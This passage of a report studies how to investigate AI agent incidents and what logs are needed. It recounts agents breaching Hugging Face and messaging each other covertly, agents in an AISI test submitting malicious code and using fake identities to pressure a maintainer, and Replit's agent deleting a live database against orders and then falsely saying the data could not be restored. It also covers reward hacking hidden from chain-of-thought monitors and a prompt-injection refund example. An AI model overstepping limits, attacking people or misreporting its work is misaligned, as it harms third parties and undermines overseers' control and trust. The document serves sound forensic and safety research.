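On 27 June, the responders could see the alert, its source and the message board. OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the communication between agents "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. A more detailed log would probably not have changed the decision, because the responders lacked a rule about which findings to pass on and to whom. Knight Capital's staff also had warnings and did not act on them.

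OpenAI kept evidence from this period by preserving the compromised repository's storage before replacing the repository. Wijk and colleagues write that switching to a new repository erased the messages on the old board. This presumably means that agents could no longer read them, not that OpenAI had no copy.

Seven days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were investigating the same event. When OpenAI offered the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI understood the connection. Hugging Face then reported that, in its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

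So the companies matched their records using details that happened to appear in both. Orders in the Consolidated Audit Trail carry a shared identifier, but nothing required these agents to carry one traceable to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by 17 July, when OpenAI wrote to it as a customer, one question about it could have saved three days. But a victim has good reasons not to share such details with every customer who asks.

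OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It probably would have, since the reasoning text is so explicit. But OpenAI made that estimate when it knew what to look for, and an alert on 27 June did not stop the run.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The second incident came to light on 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a research system during a cybersecurity test. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of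 the alert.

Staff could tell from the network record where to look, but not what the agent was doing or why. The record also came late, because the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

To find out how far the problem went, AISI reviewed all 122 test runs using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are uncertain because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and a single unusual run may have raised the total.

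Because AISI had every transcript, it could test whether a faulty prompt explained the agents' behavior. In some runs, the faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. If AISI had kept only the transcript of the worst run, it might have blamed the prompt.

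The transcripts did not establish whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI described the evidence as mixed. An agent might write in one passage that a scenario looks fictional and treat its target as real in another. The transcript alone would not show which belief, if either, influenced its actions.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI used replay to test whether the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. Telling the model explicitly that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, which counts against that theory. When AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that the attack would be harmful, which suggests that it did not need to be taught this. The theory remains possible because a model might not believe what the prompt says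 about the target, particularly in something that resembles a test.

AISI also ran the scenario on newer Claude models, which attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because the newer models may behave better in general or only when a situation looks like a test. The difference would matter a great deal to a company deploying them.

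AISI could do these experiments because it had designed the scenario and still had access to the model. An investigator looking into an incident at a private company would often have neither the original environment nor permission to run it again, even with the full transcript.

### A deleted database at Replit

Both incidents happened during tests at organisations that keep unusually detailed records. A more ordinary incident occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

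The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's screenshots of the conversation and statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, as Lemkin had reported, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a postmortem.

The evidence about why it happened is much weaker. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. Journalists reported this as a confession, but the reply was new text that the model generated after the event. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then did. Because the agent was wrong about something easy to check, its explanation of why it acted deserves little trust.

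An investigator would want the tool calls and results from just before the deletion, to check whether the queries had come back empty. The assembled prompt would show whether the model had failed to follow Lemkin's instruction or the scaffolding was at fault for letting it drop out of a long conversation. Replit may well have these records, but a customer's screenshots don't contain them.

There was also no record of authorisation to check. Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze on changes, so his instruction existed only as text in the conversation. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, a change that should prevent a repeat whichever explanation is right.

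### Would any mandate have required these records?

The most useful records for the OpenAI incident were the transcripts with their reasoning text, the contents of the message board and Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI kept the transcripts for its own purposes. The AI Act would not have required it to keep them, because the Act exempts testing before release.

If Article 12 had applied, a minimal log might have listed each run's model version, start time, end time and score. Investigators would have had tens of thousands of such entries, with no reference to Hugging Face in any of them. An additional field giving the reason each run ended might have explained why so many agents stopped on 12 July, a question that even a full transcript can leave open.

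A mandate would be even less likely to cover the message board, because it was part of a software package repository and nobody at OpenAI had intended agents to communicate there. A rule requiring companies to log every tool call would have captured most of the messages indirectly, as agents wrote or read them, but it would not have given investigators the separate copy they used to check the transcripts.

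The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, but it covers only the report written afterwards. OpenAI could give a root cause because it had kept the transcripts, though the code didn't require it to. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A short description of the incident satisfies this requirement, and most of the law's definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the July intrusion may not qualify.

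Hugging Face's platform logs are the records that existing law is most likely to cover. A 2024 EU regulation under the NIS2 directive requires cloud providers and certain other online companies to log network traffic, logins and privileged access where appropriate. They must also synchronise their clocks where feasible so that they can compare logs from different systems. If Hugging Face falls under this regulation, it would have had to keep some of the logs it used. The regulation would not have given it the agents' commands from the outside sandbox.

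AISI's case looks similar. Ordinary network monitoring detected the problem, and security rules commonly call for such records. The explanation came from the agent's transcripts, which no general UK law requires anyone to keep. AISI got its best evidence about how the model's beliefs related to its behaviour by replaying the incident, but no mandate requires an organisation to preserve a model and test environment so that others can do this.

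In both 2026 incidents, the AI Act's main weakness would have been the content of the logs rather than how long organisations had to keep them. OpenAI's timeline goes back to 20 April and OpenAI completed its report in August, so the Act's six-month minimum would have been long enough.

The Replit case is the most typical of the three and the furthest from being covered by any logging mandate. Software development is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 12 will not apply to a similar deletion in 2028. A customer whose agent deletes a database will still depend on the supplier for the tool calls and prompts, unless the contract gives the customer a right to them.

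## Experiments in reconstructing agent behaviour from traces

Laboratory researchers can usually check a reconstruction of an agent's behaviour against a known correct answer. Investigators of the 2026 incidents had no such answer, so when Hugging Face and the outside investigators disagreed about the agents' motive, nobody could check who was right.

### What an assistant leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. It takes instructions through apps such as Telegram and relies on a language model of the user's choice. They read its source code to learn where it might store data and installed it on a clean virtual machine. Then they performed one action at a time, such as sending a voice message or adding a calendar event, and copied the whole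 disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to list the files each action had created, deleted, renamed or altered, and to check the contents against what they had done.

| Question | Where they found evidence |
|---|---|
| What could the agent do? | Configuration file and its backups; text files setting out its persona and limits |
| What did it know? | Daily memory notes, a long-term memory file and a profile of the user |
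| What did the user ask? | Session transcripts; a folder of received images and voice notes |
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results in the session transcripts |
| Did it act unprompted? | Run histories of scheduled tasks; records of helper agents |

The session transcripts were the richest source, because a single file holds the messages, the tool calls, their results, any change of model, and any reasoning text the model's provider returned. As in Codex, each result repeats the identifier of its tool call. Deleting a session only renames its transcript. OpenClaw's separate runtime logs, however, last only 24 hours. Until then, investigators can check the transcript against them, since a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript may mean that someone has tampered with the transcript.

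Transcripts can also mislead. When the main agent starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that file could wrongly blame a person for those instructions. The transcripts also contain text the user may never have seen, such as the agent's reasoning, so a risk mentioned there doesn't prove that the agent warned anyone.

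The main gap is the assembled prompt, which OpenClaw does not store permanently. Gruber and Hilgert could approximate it from the memory files and the agent's recorded edits to them, but a user can also edit those files directly, and the transcript doesn't record those changes.

They sort the evidence into five "planes": reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. They tested whether the list was complete by applying it to published inventories of traces from Microsoft's AutoGen agent framework and the ChatGPT phone app, and every AI-specific item fitted. This is a weak test, since broad categories will fit most things and an inventory contains only what its compilers looked for. The planes are probably more useful as a checklist, since the AutoGen researchers, for example, had not considered reasoning text or structured records of actions as kinds of evidence.

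Identical requests sometimes left different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or edit a text file that it checks periodically. An investigator who found no scheduled job could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder. Gruber and Hilgert give three reasons for the variation: the model's wording is partly random, the software builds each prompt from memory and files that keep changing, and outside services respond differently at different times. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, while the reasoning text, the choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied. Investigators can therefore use the catalogue to decide where to look, but not to infer which traces a particular request must have left.

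### Finding the step that went wrong

Gruber and Hilgert knew what their agent had done and looked for its traces. Researchers studying "failure attribution" instead start with the log of a failed run and try to identify the agent and step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on general research questions. Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent 84 hours on this, nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

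The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where the mistake occurred was right only 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had accuracy close to zero.

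Results have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, a browsing agent retrieves a film ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. A second agent overlooks the film when comparing that ranking with another, so the final answer is five shared films instead of six. An investigator could not tell from the final answer alone whether the retrieved ranking or the comparison was wrong, but could tell by comparing the two steps.

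With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, this method named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. When the same model read the log in one go, it found the right step in only 17.9%. Stronger models do much better without such help, at least on short runs. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the step in 45% to 50% of the 126 shorter Who&When runs. Both approaches still missed the decisive step in about half of the Who&When runs they were tested on.

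Part of the difficulty lies in the logs. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of its cases even a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They built a benchmark of 220 failures, TraceElephant, that includes the full input to every model call, and then removed parts of the record to see what difference it made:

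| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without details of the system's design and configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each call | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This result is probably the most useful so far for anyone writing a logging rule, because a list of outputs gives the order of events but not what each agent knew when it acted. Replaying the system from a suspected step added less, raising step accuracy from 30% to 33%. The comparison used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better without the inputs, but no model can recover a fact that left no trace in the outputs.

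Early mistakes were especially hard to find. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later step that depends on it fails. In Magentic-One, a system with a central planner, the tests found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third.

Real logs are also far longer than most of those in the benchmarks. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that the median log in the shorter part of Who&When has 2,400 tokens. They collected 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens, still far shorter than the transcripts from the OpenAI incident. Models tended to settle on a plausible explanation before reading most of the evidence. Prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking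 it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479, although the two prompts worked equally well for GPT-5.5. On short logs, extra rounds of prompting could make results worse, because the model had nothing left to read and sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

### Why some scores are above 90%

Some recent results look much better than these. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to find the decisive step from a language model's internal signals and tested it on four benchmarks. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the logs one step at a time without special training.

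| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Trained system | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Natural | 45% | 32% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | 33% | 19% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | 36% | 29% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 27% | 16% |
| AFTraj-2K | Two-thirds planted | 84% | 54% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 91% | 64% |

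Both did far better where researchers had planted the errors. The trained system had a further advantage on the last two benchmarks because it had learned from other examples in the same collections.

Planted errors can leave clues that real errors don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, which inserts an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In one of the agent systems, the steps after that point contain no reasoning text, so choosing the last step with reasoning text finds the error in 310 of 311 runs, without reading the text. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning text after the error. Models that weren't trained on the runs lost at most nine points.

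The pattern was similar in AFTraj. A simple classifier that saw the words of only one turn at a time found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. The natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task than the planted ones, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, an investigator can learn very little about how a tool would perform on a real accident from a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy on planted errors.

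*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible attributions, and that models look more capable when a benchmark allows for this. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. The decisive error is the invention under Who&When's rule, but it is the failed check under TraceElephant's, because the system could still have recovered until then. An engineer might want to fix both, but a court deciding which of two suppliers is responsible would have to choose a rule on grounds other than the logs.

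These tools may help safety researchers sooner than they help investigators. In the 2025 experiments, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, although they were usually wrong about which step caused the failure in any one run. Knowing the agent may be enough for someone deciding which component to improve.

### Chain of thought as testimony

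Two studies from 2025 tested how far an investigator with a full activity log can trust an agent's chain of thought as an account of why it acted.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in six artificial environments where a flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned it in fewer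 than 2% of cases. Reasoning that omitted the hint was often longer than reasoning that included it, so long, detailed reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints by asking whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument in such a pair must be a rationalisation. GPT-4o mini produced these contradictory pairs at a rate of 13%, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model looks very honest in this study but rather dishonest in the other, which suggests that faithfulness depends heavily on the situation.

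Task difficulty seems to explain part of this. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a long plan is hard to carry out without working through it in text. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task required written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors generally detected more misbehaviour when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. The attack on Hugging Face required a long plan, which is a reason to give the agents' explicit planning considerable weight.

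In a more recent audit, Xu and Gao removed the reasoning text from logs with planted errors, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each became 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at finding the error. The text helped the models find the error, but this doesn't establish that it gave the real reason for the error.

For an investigator, what a chain of thought includes is therefore better evidence than what it omits. If the text sets out a plan and the tool calls carry it out, the plan is probably genuine. If the text doesn't mention a suspicious email, the email may still have influenced the agent. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, and that the agent would mention such an influence 25% of the time and never invent one. The omission then lowers the probability only to about 43% (0.375 divided by 0.875). The 25% comes from quiz questions and an old model, so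 it can't be applied directly to a 2026 agent, but the calculation shows how weak the evidence from an omission can be. A better test of a stated reason is to change the supposed influence and rerun the agent, as the AI Security Institute did after its own incident.

Investigators often will not have the original text of a model's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that the leading Claude and Gemini models, like OpenAI's models in Codex, supplied only a summary and an encrypted block. They considered Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries insightful and comprehensive, but nobody outside the provider can check a summary against the original.

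### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking it about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

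The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can depend on how busy the server is, and it can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

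The Thinking Machines team rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach later that month and reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

Deterministic serving would let an investigator confirm that a given prompt and model produce a given action. But the company must have been using deterministic serving at the time of the incident, because nobody can recreate the batch in which a past request ran. The investigator would also need the exact prompt, which OpenClaw, for example, does not keep. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider may also route requests to different models without telling the customer. For an agent, one changed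 word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different data, so a small early difference may grow quickly.

An exact rerun also would not show how often a failure happens. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of fifty, deterministic replay of the bad run will reproduce the deletion every time. The investigator has to let the runs vary to learn that the rate is 2%.

### From the laboratory to a dispute

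Every run in these benchmarks is a known failure, and the researchers usually know the correct answer as well. In a dispute, the main question may be whether the system failed at all. For example, a bank and an applicant might disagree about whether the bank's agent scored the applicant correctly. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%, but they were still using only runs known to have failed.

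The people who label the benchmarks also have no stake in the result. Even so, TraceElephant's experts scored 0.64 for agreement on the responsible step before they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts hired by opposing sides would probably agree less, and they would have no duty to reach a consensus. A tool's published accuracy would not resolve their disagreement either, because a method that is right 53% of the time across a benchmark may be much more or less accurate on a particular log, depending on the log's length and how early the error occurred.

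Researchers also mostly work with records that nobody has tampered with. The failures in Who&When are wrong answers to research questions, and nobody had a reason to hide their causes. Gruber and Hilgert ran their assistant themselves, on one operating system, and did not study how long its traces last or what an investigator could recover from memory or network traffic. After a real incident, the company that holds the log may also face a claim for damages, and the agent may have altered some of the files.

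Finally, all these methods need the text of the run. Step accuracy fell to 17% when readers had only the outputs, and the only output in the three-line log that might satisfy Article 12 is a score.

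## What a log must contain to show which step caused an outcome

Even a log of every prompt, tool call and result shows only the order of events. To establish that a particular step caused the outcome, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if that step had gone differently. The experts who labelled the failures in Who&When did this by judgement. Testing it by experiment requires changing the step and running the agent again, which is possible only with the right records.

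*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier, but someone reading an ordered log would naturally suspect the call.

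### Redrawing a step

Shah's software treats each step as a random draw from the actions the model might have taken. To test a step, it keeps everything before that step unchanged, has the same model decide again from the same prompt, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original. If the agent issues the refund in only 30 of 100 reruns from the decision step, that decision affected the outcome. Rerunning from the confirmation message would never undo the refund, because the refund has already been issued by then. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the prompt or swap the model.

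Rerunning a step also reruns every step after it. Rerunning the order lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the lookup appears to have influenced the outcome even if it returned the same order every time.

### A chain with a known answer

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how badly this can mislead, using an artificial chain of four steps. Each step's action is 0 or 1:

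- a₀ is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- a₁, a retrieval, is also a coin flip. A 1 might stand for a document that supports approving a loan.
- a₂ is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- a₃, a tool call, copies the retrieval if a random number u₃ between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃. In the run under investigation, actions a₀ to a₃ were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y = 1. The value of u₃ was 0.77.

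Mahale defines three effects of a step k. Below, a′ is the redrawn action and E[Y] is the average outcome over many reruns.

- The marginal total effect lets every later step decide again with fresh randomness: E[Y | aₖ = a′] − y.
- The common-random-numbers total effect lets later steps decide again, but with the random numbers u they had in the actual run: E[Y | aₖ = a′, later randomness = u] − y.
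- The direct effect holds later steps to the actions they actually took: E[Y | aₖ = a′, later actions = actual actions] − y.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, same randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| a₂, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing a₀ also redraws the retrieval. The retrieval is then 1 half the time, and so is the tool call, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same result. The irrelevant step, a₀, and the decisive one, the retrieval, therefore both get −0.50. Mahale proves that they match on every run of this chain, so more reruns would not separate them. Redrawing either a₂ or the tool call leaves the retrieval at 1 but gives the tool call a one-in-ten chance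 of doing the opposite, which lowers the average to 0.95.

With the original randomness, redrawing a₀ changes nothing, because the retrieval's coin flip has the same result as before. Redrawing the retrieval can still change the outcome. Since u₃ is 0.77, the tool call copies the retrieval's result, so the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The retrieval's direct effect is smaller because holding the tool call at 1 lets only half of the outcome change. The remaining −0.25 is the retrieval's effect through the tool call. This split is less reliable than it looks because, when the redrawn retrieval is 0, holding the tool call at 1 creates a combination that the system would produce only one time in ten.

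### When zero does not mean irrelevant

In about one run in ten, u₃ is 0.9 or higher and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval does. The retrieval's total effect is zero under either method, which makes it look irrelevant even though its direct effect has a size of 0.25. More reruns would not change this, because the zero comes from two influences cancelling out.

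The figure of one in ten depends on the numbers Mahale chose. The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the outcome. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the retrieval's total effect on those runs would be 0.1 in size, compared with a direct effect of 0.3. The total effect would still be a large understatement, though not a false zero. Mahale does not know how often exact or partial cancellation happens in real systems.

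A measured effect of zero can also mean that the redraw never changed the action. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing it would return the same call every time, and the measured effect would be zero even if the outcome depended heavily on that call. An investigator should therefore check how often the redrawn action differed from the original. It may hardly ever differ if the agent is almost certain to choose a particular action.

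Another complication is that a language model can return to an idea after losing it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of a sentence in a model's reasoning by redrawing it and everything after it. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. But *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that a removed sentence often reappears later in different words, so a single redraw can miss its importance. For example, the support agent might decide against the refund when its decision is redrawn, then read the hidden instruction again and issue the refund a step later. Editing the customer's message would be a better test than redrawing any one step.

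### Where the outcome became inevitable

Fresh randomness makes early steps look important, so Shah's software picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last step at which deciding again could have saved the run. In the refund example it is the decision, because after that the agent goes through with the refund.

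Mahale applied both methods to 60 runs of the four-step chain. Shah's rule identified the tool call as the cause in all 60. The other method, which picks the step with the largest effect when the original randomness is kept, identified the retrieval in 52. In the other eight, the tool call had gone against the retrieval, and both methods identified the tool call. That seems right, because the tool call had done something unusual in those runs.

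On the 52 runs where they disagree, both answers are defensible because they identify different things. The tool call was the last point where the outcome could still have changed, which a company needs to know when deciding where to require a person's approval. The retrieval step's own action made most of the difference, and that matters more to an engineer choosing what to repair. A company that names a "cause" in an incident report should say which of these it means.

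Shah's answer can also depend on the number of reruns. With only twenty reruns, an effect of 0.05 would usually be indistinguishable from zero, so the rule would probably select the retrieval after all.

Neither approach works well when two steps cause a failure only together. Suppose the refund goes out only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction and a later check also fails. Correcting either step prevents the refund, so each looks fully responsible. But if the other step is resampled as well, each can look almost irrelevant. Shah's software offers a second calculation, the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45. Calculating the Shapley value takes many more reruns. Mahale leaves out such interactions between steps.

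### Four levels and twelve requirements

Mahale works backwards from these calculations to what a provider would have to record, and sets out four levels:

- Level 0 is what the AI Act asks for, meaning technical documentation and whatever events the provider chooses to log.
- At level 1, an investigator can recover the steps behind one decision and put them in order.
- At level 2, an investigator can change one step and rerun the rest with its original randomness.
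- At level 3, the findings can withstand a hostile reader, including on how uncertain they are.

The first four requirements in the table bring a log to level 1, the next five to level 2 and the last three to level 3. The costs are Mahale's estimates.

| Demand | Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order and content | Identifiers for the run, the step and the earlier step whose output it used | Low |
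| | The type of step, such as a model call or a retrieval | Low |
| | Every input and output, or a digital fingerprint of content stored elsewhere | Grows with use |
| | The fixed rule that turns the run into an outcome | Low |
| Randomness and versions | A key that regenerates each random choice | Free at the start, impossible to add later |
| | The probabilities the model gave to its options | High |
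| | The versions of the model, software and hardware | Low |
| Tool state | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Low |
| | What each tool read from outside, and when | Grows with use |
| Retention and shared identifiers | The log, for as long as the technical documentation | A policy decision |
| | A shared identifier, or one company that answers for the whole run | Needs other companies |
| Reporting | The direction of each effect, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Low |

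Mahale's claim that most monitoring software already delivers level 1 seems optimistic, given that SWE-agent lost tool calls in most of Dai and colleagues' runs and OpenClaw does not keep its assembled prompts. The fixed rule is also easier to write for some agents than for others. "The score is below 560" would work for the bank's credit-scoring agent, but no simple rule can determine whether a chatbot gave misleading advice.

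Mahale considers the random key the most important requirement to adopt early. The key has to depend only on the run, the step and the rerun number. If the software instead takes the next number from a running sequence, a rerun with one extra step uses different numbers from then on, and the investigator gets fresh randomness without knowing it.

Recording the key helps only if the model's servers otherwise return the same answer to the same prompt. Ensuring this made generation about a third slower in the SGLang tests. A company that rents a model through another company's interface may also have no control over how the model picks its tokens.

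Investigators may be able to infer some of the information missing from a log. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way of choosing tokens in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who keeps the random numbers can reuse them with a changed prompt to see what the model would have written. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this method to generate versions of a student's essay that would earn a different mark. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the random numbers from text that a model has already produced. An investigator with the exact model and prompt could try this on an old log, although many different sets of numbers are consistent with the same text.

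Logging the probabilities takes a lot of storage because a model assigns one to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes a token. They become useful once the changed run starts to differ from the original, since the same random number may then select a different token merely because the list of options has shifted. In Mahale's simulations, with a moderate difference between the two runs, the best possible method kept the same token 82% of the time. Sharing only the random number kept it as little as 0.4% of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Mahale says that leaving out the probabilities would widen the uncertainty without making attribution impossible. But at 0.4%, sharing the number would achieve almost nothing, so a provider that used this method might need the probabilities. The simulations used artificial distributions rather than a language model.

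The log must record tool state because some actions are dangerous to repeat. For example, replaying the Replit agent's decision with the real tool could delete the live database again. To prevent this, the log would mark the deletion tool as unsafe, and the replay software would have to refuse to run it and record the refusal. Shah avoids the problem by using only simulated tools.

Mahale wants the log kept for as long as the technical documentation, which the AI Act requires providers to keep for ten years. The paper does not discuss how keeping detailed logs for ten years would fit with data protection law. The twelve requirements also do not include keeping the model itself, so replay could become impossible long before the ten years are up.

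The reporting requirement guards against expressing the effect through later steps as a share of the total when the direct effect has the opposite sign. This can happen when a retrieval supports approving a loan but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through later steps is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 would give a share of 133%, which is meaningless.

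### Do investigators need this much?

Mahale derived the specification from formulas and tested the formulas only on small artificial chains. No provider has tried to meet the specification. In ordinary monitoring software, the steps that stand out are those that took longest, produced the most text or came last. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether those steps are the ones that caused the decision, but the experiment needed a live system making regulated decisions. No such system was available, so the question remains unanswered.

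Accident investigators often reach conclusions from less complete records. At Tempe, they used Uber's log of classifications and their knowledge of the software's design to explain why the car did not brake in time. In the USAir case, the NTSB used the laws of flight to infer the rudder's movement from the aircraft's recorded motion, though it called its conclusion only "most likely". Nobody has comparable laws for a language model, so an investigator who wants to know how it would have behaved has to run it.

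*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Security Institute reran part of its own incident without any record of the original randomness. The researchers had the scaffolding summarise the run up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Even when they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

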